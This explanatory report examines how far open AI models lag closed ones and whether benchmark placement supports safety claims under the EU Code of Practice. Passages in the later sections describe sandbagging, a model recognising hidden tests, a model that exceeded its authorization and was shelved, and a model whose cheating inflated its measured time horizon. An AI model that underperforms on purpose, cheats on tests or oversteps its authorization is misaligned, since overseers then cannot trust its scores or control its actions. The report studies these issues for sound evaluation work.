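Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models, argue that most of the gap comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They object that CAISI extrapolated the first score from a subset, keeps the second benchmark private and scores the third differently from the public leaderboard. The table supports their claim about where the gap comes from. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on these three and by at most 5 on any other benchmark, and it leads on four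 of the nine.

Equal weights did not give the domains equal influence either, because scores near 100% provide little information about ability on a fitted scale. A task that V4 Pro has a 46% chance of solving provides more than eight times as much information as one it has a 97% chance of solving, so the mathematics benchmarks, where it did best, have little influence on the fit. This is a sound reason for hard benchmarks to have more influence, but it also makes the lag depend heavily on which ones CAISI happened to have.

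CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, included GPT-5's scores on four of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all four, by 74% to 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 96% to 92% on SMT and 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME. CAISI may have changed its setup between the two evaluations, but if the scores are comparable, these four benchmarks alone would have put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5 and made the lag shorter than eight months.

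Brand and Lambert also object to the test setup. CAISI's agents work in a simple loop with a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work inside more elaborate software such as Claude Code. Lambert and Brand (2025) had already written in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that CAISI's SWE-bench Verified scores for an earlier DeepSeek model were far from the accepted results. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budgets. It says it controlled the software and budgets to keep models comparable. That answers the objection if the simple setup holds every model back equally, but nobody has shown that it does.

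Better software might not shorten the lag, because it would help closed models too. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, but Lambert thinks the true gap is larger.

### Why Epoch AI gets four months

Epoch AI's estimate in May was four months, half of CAISI's. It is an average over the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and it doesn't include V4 Pro, which had no ECI value yet.

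For each day, Epoch AI finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model. It compares the two models within each bootstrap refit of the index and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits.

This rule resolves uncertain comparisons in favor of open models. Noisier data would make it harder to show that an older closed model was better, so the measured lag would shrink even if no model had improved. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 ECI points by 14 points a year gives about seven months, and the gap's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points becomes six to nine months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months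 apart.

Much of the disagreement between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight therefore comes from the conversion rule. The two-month and eight-month estimates for V4 Pro are better evidence of how benchmark choice affects the result, because CAISI produced both by matching the same model to older ones. For the same reason, Epoch AI's four months should be compared with its own earlier estimate of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, not with CAISI's figure.

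An independent comparison of 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This fits Epoch AI's suspicion that open developers tune their models harder to public tests. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and degraded serving by those companies may account for part of the difference.

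Single benchmarks give other lags, with more noise. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a 60-photo test of furniture assembly. Scores on the test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about 5 points a month. A score of 80% on 60 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, which equals about a month of progress. The photos come from only three pieces of furniture, so the real error is probably larger.

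### Later estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for hacking skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares two open models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, with older closed models and finds that they are four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 found lags of six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers capabilities more broadly, estimates a lag of four to eight months using other organisations' data.

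Even within hacking, the estimated gap depends on the kind of task. On 70 short tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models, since it did not try to find the best settings for each.

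GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has the widest set of estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed it level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Opus 4.6 on hacking. yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index, a single score that the company Artificial Analysis computes from many benchmarks.

| Estimate for GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
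| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI and AISI agree closely on hacking when both use relatively short tasks. Z.ai's claim is again the most favorable. CAISI again disputes it with PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro scored 44%.

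The fall in CAISI's estimate from eight months behind for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2 does not show that Chinese developers closed the gap by two months. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's three weak spots, from the later fit, which used 15 benchmarks. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

In May, CAISI promised a fuller description of its method. It does not seem to have published a separate paper, but an appendix to the GLM-5.2 report gives some of the missing details. CAISI counts a model as frontier if its fitted capability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country. It draws a straight line through the frontier models since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and shades a 95% band around it. The band applies to the line, not to individual models, so a single model's lag read off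 the line needs a wider margin than the shaded band.

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, but the GLM-5.2 report came out in July, as did a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the British institute. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) could run only a few hacking tests on Kimi K3. They estimated its overall hacking capability from one 41-task benchmark, ExploitBench, and warned that the estimate's interval is wider than for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points, so the setup or scoring had probably changed. The two institutes wrote that Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest leading models and above GLM-5.2, but did not convert its position into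 months.

All these lags measure the age of the closed models that an open model has already matched, not how long open developers will need to match today's best. AISI makes this point about its own result. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier, but in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months does not predict when an open model will repeat those jumps.

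## What a place in the band shows about capability

A tester can reduce the sampling noise in a placement by using more questions. If the invented benchmark had 4,000 questions instead of 200 and the candidate still led reference model E by 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.7 to 3.3 points. The tester could then conclude that the candidate is ahead of E on questions of this kind, with this prompt, software and token budget.

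Most readers want to know something broader, such as whether the candidate is better at chemistry or more capable in general. Inferring the broader claim from the narrow one can go wrong in several ways, and repeating the runs doesn't help with any of them.

### One model, two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, the benchmark's developer tested OpenAI's new flagship model on the same semi-private games with two different pieces of software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

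| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the best in each column and come from different effort levels. When effort is equal, the gap between the setups is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort.

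The setups differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard software discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again before each move. The provider's setup keeps the reasoning and summarises a conversation that grows too long. With those two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

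Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other developers' models, because ARC Prize gives every model the same standard interface. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9%, which it scored with different software, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra still leads by 55 points on the standard setup, but the other 37 points in the reported gap come from the change of software.

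OpenAI objects that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product both do so. The standard setup therefore tests the models under conditions that users of those products don't encounter, which is a good reason to prefer the higher figure as an estimate of what Astra can do. Identical software can also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that relies on its earlier reasoning loses more when the software discards it than a model that writes full notes. But if each model runs in its own developer's software, the score also reflects the quality of that software.

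A tester who has the resources should run the candidate and all the reference models in both setups, as ARC Prize now plans to do for its leaderboard. If the candidate is above the band in both, the choice of setup doesn't matter. If it is above in only one, the tester has to name that setup when making the claim.

OpenAI was suspicious of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the model had done well at other games. OpenAI found the cause by reading the logs, in which the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

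A better setup also makes old reference scores unusable. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its software, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI reran the key models and removed the older results from its default chart, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If it had tested only new models with the new setup, they would have looked too strong beside the old ones.

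### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified includes problems whose tests reject correct programs and problems whose answers models have already seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

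In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave fewer than 15 sound problems for better models to solve.

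A test that rejects every solution leaves the models' order alone, but a leak may reach only some of them. Suppose that 20 typical questions in the invented benchmark leak, that a model that has seen them gets all 20 right, and that the original scores are the true ones:

| | Lowest reference (A) | Highest reference (E) | Candidate | Candidate's lead over E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 62.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 2.0 points |
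| Leak to all six models | 65.8% | 75.7% | 77.5% | 1.8 points |
| Leak to the candidate only | 62.0% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 4.5 points |

The leak to all six models raises every score and narrows the band slightly but does not change their order, while the leak to the candidate alone more than doubles its lead.

Leaked solutions raise a model's score more when the questions are faulty. If the tests require a name that the problem never states, the problem is easy for a model that remembers the original fix but nearly impossible for one that has never seen it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, while only 2.4 points separated the first and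 seventh entries in the leaderboard snapshot that Xu and colleagues analysed.

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every problem for up to 15 turns each. Another model judged how much they revealed, and a check on the worst cases confirmed that GPT-5 had not supplied the answers itself. All three models could recite parts of some fixes or problem descriptions. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both.

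This is good evidence that all three developers' models had seen some of the problems. But OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points each model gained, so we can't tell from the audit whether the leaks changed the order. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

A tester can estimate how much prior exposure to the questions affected a candidate model's placement by writing new questions of the same kind and running all the models on both sets. If every score falls by about the same amount, the new questions may be harder. If the candidate's score falls much further than the others, the candidate had probably seen the old questions. A model that repeatedly gives the wrong answers in a faulty answer key may also have memorised them.

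### Equal totals, different skills

The overall scores on the invented benchmark could also hide a large difference in skills. The candidate got 21 questions right that E got wrong, and E got 17 right that the candidate got wrong. Suppose that half of the 200 questions are physics and half are chemistry, that 20 of the candidate's 21 are physics, and that all 17 of E's are chemistry. The candidate would then lead by 20 points in physics but trail by 16 in chemistry, so its overall lead of 2 points would be a poor guide for a chemist choosing between them.

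Real models differ in this way, though usually less sharply. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half of the variation and gives every benchmark listed a positive weight, so it resembles general capability.

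The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks where a model carries out long tasks or operates a computer, and negative weights to video, visual prediction and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data and found the second only borderline significant. It also had to fill in missing scores using similar models, which could blur or exaggerate this pattern.

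Later data support this. Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for single fields. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general value of 160, but less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have had a software engineering value above their general value. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics values of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general values.

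A Bayesian version of the index, from summer 2026, estimates each model's ability in four areas: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people. No single scale could order all the people and models, because most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

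The four-ability fit predicts left-out scores better than a single number, but its data cover only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of ten fits placed the human groups and 18 of the models differently on long practical tasks. A four-number profile is more realistic than a single rank, but each number is less certain because there are so few scores per model.

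### How much one number predicts

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model and say they chose one for simplicity. Their fit works better than that suggests, accounting for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the fit matches the scores used to produce it, which is easier than predicting new ones.

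Benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. In Epoch AI's comparison, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. Correlations between the ECI and individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but the index is partly built from those same benchmarks.

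Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. Almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. A reference band usually contains models of similar age and strength, which are much harder to order. If scores on one benchmark vary only a quarter as much within a band as across the full set, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, a correlation of 0.73 falls to about 0.26. A single number can therefore track progress over several years very well but be poor at predicting which of two similar models will do better on a new task.

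How well a model's place in the band predicts its performance on untested tasks also depends on why the benchmarks agree. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. A single underlying ability may govern performance on very different tasks, in which case a model near the top of the band should also do well on untested ones. Or developers may be training many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would then look much the same, but a high place would be little evidence of a skill that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for separate abilities.

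A tester can check for uneven skills by choosing the fields in advance and reporting the gap to each reference model in each field. The choice of fields also affects any overall figure, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's lags of two and eight months showed.

### Whether equal distances mean equal gains

A placement often includes a distance as well as an order, such as 5 points above the band. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks is the same gain in ECI points as going from eight-hour to 16-hour tasks.

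Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure has steps that represent equal amounts of capability. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better, because test scores can rank people by ability without measuring how far apart they are.

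Statistical fitting doesn't remove this problem, because the shape of the assumed curve determines the distances. On the logistic curve that the ECI uses, with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% on a benchmark is a gain of 2.0 units, and going from 88% to 99% is a gain of 2.6. On a straight line, the second gain would be less than a third of the first. Both shapes fit the ECI's data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data which distances are right.

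Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since it doesn't change the broad picture of progress. He worries more that benchmark designers keep building new tests around the current models. Benchmarks since 2024 have focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. He calculates that their fitted slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The acceleration in the ECI in 2024 could partly reflect this change in the tests. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, because steeper slopes would also fit a real acceleration.

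Time horizons have a natural unit, but treating them as proportional to capability leads to odd results. Lewis uses estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to these figures, the 426-minute difference would mean that one update added more capability than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids that conclusion, but then which steps in capability count as equal depends on the choice to use logarithms.

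These arguments count strongly against statements such as "twice as capable" and much less against statements about order. Distances can still be useful if the tester ties them to something observable. On CAISI's scale, for example, a 200-point lead always multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. Lewis accepts that such a scale has real units, but they measure success on benchmark questions. A tester can also convert an ECI value into the expected score of a model at that level on a named benchmark, as Epoch AI does on its website.

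### Why a low place is weaker evidence than a high one

Once a tester has ruled out leaks and cheating, a high score is hard to explain unless the model can do the tasks, whereas a low score can have many causes besides a lack of ability. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 98.0% in the provider's setup, so the lower score greatly understated what the model could do.

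A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to give wrong answers on certain topics, or training could leave a model with a tendency to avoid the consequences of a high score, such as tighter restrictions. More runs would reproduce the low score and make it look more reliable.

A model has to recognise a test to behave differently in it, and some models sometimes recognise that a hidden grader will check their work. While working on the "edit_only" problem, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It was trying to pass, and OpenAI reports no sign that it held back. But a model that can take hidden tests into account to raise its score might also be able to underperform deliberately.

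A tester can look for sandbagging by checking whether a model fails easy questions while passing harder ones on the same topic, or whether a little training on similar questions raises its score far more than it raises comparable models' scores. A score far below what the model's other results predict is another warning sign, though it could also reflect uneven skills. These checks are unlikely to catch a small shortfall. Predictions from the ECI typically miss by about 10 points, and the candidate could move from above the band to inside it by making only five deliberate mistakes in 200 questions.

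## What a place in the band shows about safety

If people already accept the risks of one model, and a new model is no more capable, releasing the new one shouldn't do much more harm. Developers and regulators like this argument because running a few benchmarks takes far less time than testing a model with experts in biology or hacking. The argument is good for some risks, but it depends on more than benchmark scores.

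### When lower capability means lower risk

Suppose a developer has sold a model for a year, and specialists have found that it gives amateurs little help toward making a biological weapon. The developer's new, smaller model scores lower on every biology benchmark. To conclude that the new model is acceptable too, the developer has to assume five things:

1. The old model's risk was acceptable and still is.
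2. The harm depends on capability, and the benchmarks measure the capabilities that matter.
3. The new model's low scores don't come from refusals, a poor setup or deliberate underperformance.
4. The new model will have similar safeguards, tools and users.
5. The new model is no more inclined to cause harm on its own.

These assumptions are most plausible for deliberate misuse, where a person supplies the bad intention and the model supplies the skill. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every developer who signs the chapter must examine. Two of them, help with weapons of mass destruction and help with large cyberattacks, mainly involve such misuse. The third, manipulation of large numbers of people, also depends on how many people use the model. The fourth, loss of control, can come from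 a model's tendencies as much as from its capabilities.

The chapter lists capabilities and "propensities" as separate sources of risk. The propensities include disregard for the law, discriminatory bias, making things up and unreliable performance. A weaker model may well be worse on some of these. For example, a model that knows less medicine is less useful to a poisoner, but it is also more likely to give a patient wrong advice.

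The argument is probably strongest for theft. Under the chapter, a developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. But a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task, so "inferior" has to be interpreted carefully.

### Relative capability assessment

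Developers call this kind of comparison a relative capability assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body on its members' practices, defines it as comparing a new model with previously evaluated ones to draw conclusions about relative risk. For example, a developer may check whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model it has already judged safe enough to release.

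The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways for a new model to pass. It can be less capable than a model that was safe without any safeguards, or it can be about as capable as a model that is safe because of particular safeguards, provided the developer gives the new model similar ones. In the second case, the scores show only that the new model would be roughly as dangerous as the old one if neither had safeguards. Its safety then depends on whether the safeguards work as well on it as they do on the old model.

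Two other methods test for danger more directly. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model has a skill that attackers need and often lack, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, two groups of novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for a large part of an attack, one group with the model and one without, and the testers compare their success rates. The Forum considers a relative assessment usually sufficient for models below the frontier, and suggests the other two methods for models that a relative assessment can't clear.

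The Forum looks for benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, still separate strong models from one another, and give stable results when prompts are reworded. A benchmark that tracks general capability is good at showing that a model is weaker overall, but it can miss a narrow improvement in virology. The Forum therefore wants subject experts to look for such cases. It also wants a separate assessment when a model gains a new kind of ability. A model that can help with practical laboratory work in a new way may deserve thorough testing even if it scores below the frontier on general benchmarks.

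Refusals can make a model look safer than it is. If the candidate in the invented example refused one question in ten at random, its score would fall from 75% to 67.5%, well below E's 73%. Someone who got around the refusals would still have a model that scores 75%. Testers therefore need to check whether a low score comes from missing knowledge or from refusals, and some developers keep versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions for this purpose.

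The noise matters more when a model is close to a dangerous level. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it scores 90% on the invented benchmark. The candidate's 95% confidence interval ends at 81%, so it is probably well short of that level, and whether it is slightly better or worse than E makes little difference. If the dangerous level were 78%, it would be inside the interval, and a comparison with E would not show whether the candidate had reached it. The Forum also distinguishes between models far from a threshold and models near it. It adds that developers may prefer to test too many models in depth rather than too few, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

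### Safe reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The EU has turned this comparison into a formal rule. Developers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

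Appendix 2 of the chapter defines a "safe reference model" for each risk separately. A model qualifies under three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter came out, or it has completed the chapter's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
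- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, a model can qualify by age instead of testing, so one from spring 2025 may never have gone through the full assessment. This leniency is limited because a model that old is also far weaker than today's leading models, so it can't serve as evidence that a model near the current frontier is safe.

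The second condition limits which models can serve as references. Samwald and colleagues presume that a developer knows enough only about its own models and models for which it has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters. A competitor's closed model will seldom qualify. Most developers will therefore compare a new model with one of their own older models rather than with a band built from several companies' models.

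A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three more tests. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". And the developer must not know of any difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. Minor gains in capability don't count if they don't materially increase the risk. The developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

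If the model passes, the developer doesn't have to find independent evaluators to test it before release or give outside evaluators free access to it afterward. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models. It still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office, but the exemption removes the independent testers most likely to notice if the comparison were wrong.

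If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. Appendix 2 does not expressly stop a model that passed by comparison from becoming the next reference once it meets the other conditions. If a developer allowed a true gain of 2 points each time, the fifth model in such a chain could be 10 points better than the original. Comparing each new model with the original reference would prevent this.

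Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still make many decisions by their own criteria, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The width of a margin is one such decision. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

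The AI Office could also settle the question itself. It can issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, and includes a detailed checklist. A similar document on Appendix 2 could specify how large a margin is negligible and how wide a safety margin is sufficient.

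### How often the benchmark rule gives the wrong answer

Appendix 2 gives no number for either margin, though the sizes matter a great deal. For two models that both score about 70% on the same 200 questions, the standard error of the gap is 3.24 points (rounded to 3.2 in the table of repeated runs). Suppose a developer runs five such benchmarks with independent errors, and the new model passes each one if it beats the reference by no more than the allowed margin.

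| Allowed margin | Identical model passes all five | Model truly 5 points better passes a single benchmark | Model 5 points better on one benchmark and identical on four passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 points | 21% | 18% | 5% |
| 5.3 points | 77% | 54% | 44% |

If the rule is taken literally, with no margin, a second copy of the reference model has an even chance of passing each benchmark and about a 3% chance of passing all five (about 4% counting exact ties, which pass). Each further benchmark roughly halves that chance, to 0.1% with ten, so a developer who wants the exemption has a reason to run as few as possible.

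The margin of 5.3 points is 1.645 standard errors, which an identical model exceeds on a single benchmark only 5% of the time. The rule passes most identical models, but it also passes many better ones. The most worrying case is in the last column, where a model that has improved only in virology passes 44% of the time, even though it may be the kind of model the rule is needed to catch.

When the rule wrongly rejects a model that is no more dangerous than the reference, the developer pays for outside evaluators and may have to delay the release. When it wrongly passes a more dangerous model, the public bears the risk. The developer chooses the margin, and a wider one reduces its chance of facing these evaluations and delays but increases the risk to the public.

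Adding questions helps only if the margin is fixed in points. With 2,000 questions on each benchmark and a 2-point margin, an identical model passes all five benchmarks 88% of the time, while a model that is 5 points better passes a given benchmark only 0.2% of the time. With no margin, an identical model passes all five about 3% of the time, however many questions the developer adds.

A margin defined in standard errors has the opposite fault, because it widens as the number of questions falls. On a benchmark with 50 questions, 1.645 standard errors is 10.7 points, and a model that is truly 5 points better passes 81% of the time.

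The chapter's negligible margin of error lets a slightly higher score pass, but its safety margin should make passing harder. A developer can allow for both by running a one-sided equivalence test on every benchmark, with the limit set at the largest true gain that would not materially change the risk.

With a limit of 5 points, a model that is truly 5 points better passes a single benchmark 5% of the time, regardless of the number of questions. An identical model passes all five benchmarks 2% of the time with 200 questions each and over 99% of the time with 2,000. If nobody can write 2,000 good questions about a dangerous subject, running each model ten times on the original 200 raises the 2% to about 30%, assuming that a third of each model's variance comes from its answers. Under this version of the rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, who can reduce it by testing more.

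### The same capability, different risk

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are one model with different safeguards. If testers could switch the safeguards off, both would get the same capability benchmark scores apart from noise, and they would fall in the same reference band. They would still differ in what a stranger could get them to do, which the benchmark scores alone would not show. Appendix 2 allows for this by not letting a developer treat a model as similarly safe if it knows of weaker safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

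Safety also depends on who has access to a model. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have focused their evaluations of biological risk on ordinary public use and have covered other settings, such as trusted-access programs for selected users, less consistently. It also finds that the evaluations are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. An outsider placing several companies' models on one scale of biological risk would first have to adjust for those differences.

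Two models can also differ in what they do without being asked. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to its flagship model, after it fell short in internal tests of alignment, which means acting as its developers and users intend. The model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. A capability benchmark can't detect this unless it also checks how the model gets its results, and a model that exceeds its authorization may even score higher. When METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success, the model's time horizon rose from 11 hours to over 270.

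The benchmark comparison therefore tests only part of similarity. The only check on the rest is the requirement that the developer know of no dangerous difference in tendencies, and even a developer that hasn't looked for such differences meets it.

### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

A tester could avoid some of these problems by building the band from safety benchmarks, which are meant to measure qualities such as honesty or resistance to misuse, but these benchmarks may partly measure capability too. *Safetywashing* (2024), a large meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, warns that ordinary capability research can raise scores on some of them without reducing overall risk. Developers could then present those gains as progress on safety.

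Tests of whether a model knows how sure to be show how this happens. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Calibration error measures only how far the stated confidence is from the actual success rate. Three invented models, each of which states the same confidence for every answer, would score as follows:

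| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and accurate about itself | 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 points |
| Strong and overconfident | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 10 points |
| Weak and accurate about itself | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 points |

The overconfident model looks much safer than the weak model on the Brier score, even though the weak model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and the overconfident model gives every answer with full confidence. Most of the difference in their scores comes from how many questions each model got right.

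*Safetywashing* favors measures like calibration error, which exclude general capability by design. Researchers could instead adopt a convention, such as comparing safety methods only on the same model, but they may drop it when a benchmark becomes popular. Early researchers studying robustness to corrupted data proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted toward measures that correlate more strongly with capability.

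The meta-analysis dates from July 2024, so a tester should recheck the correlation on current models. If safety scores correlate at 0.9 with a capability index, capability accounts for 81% of their variation, and a model's place in the safety band mostly repeats its capability placement. A tester could separate the two by comparing each model's safety score with the score expected for its capability, but five reference models are too few to estimate the expected score well. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, because a very noisy benchmark correlates weakly with everything.

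### When failures are rare

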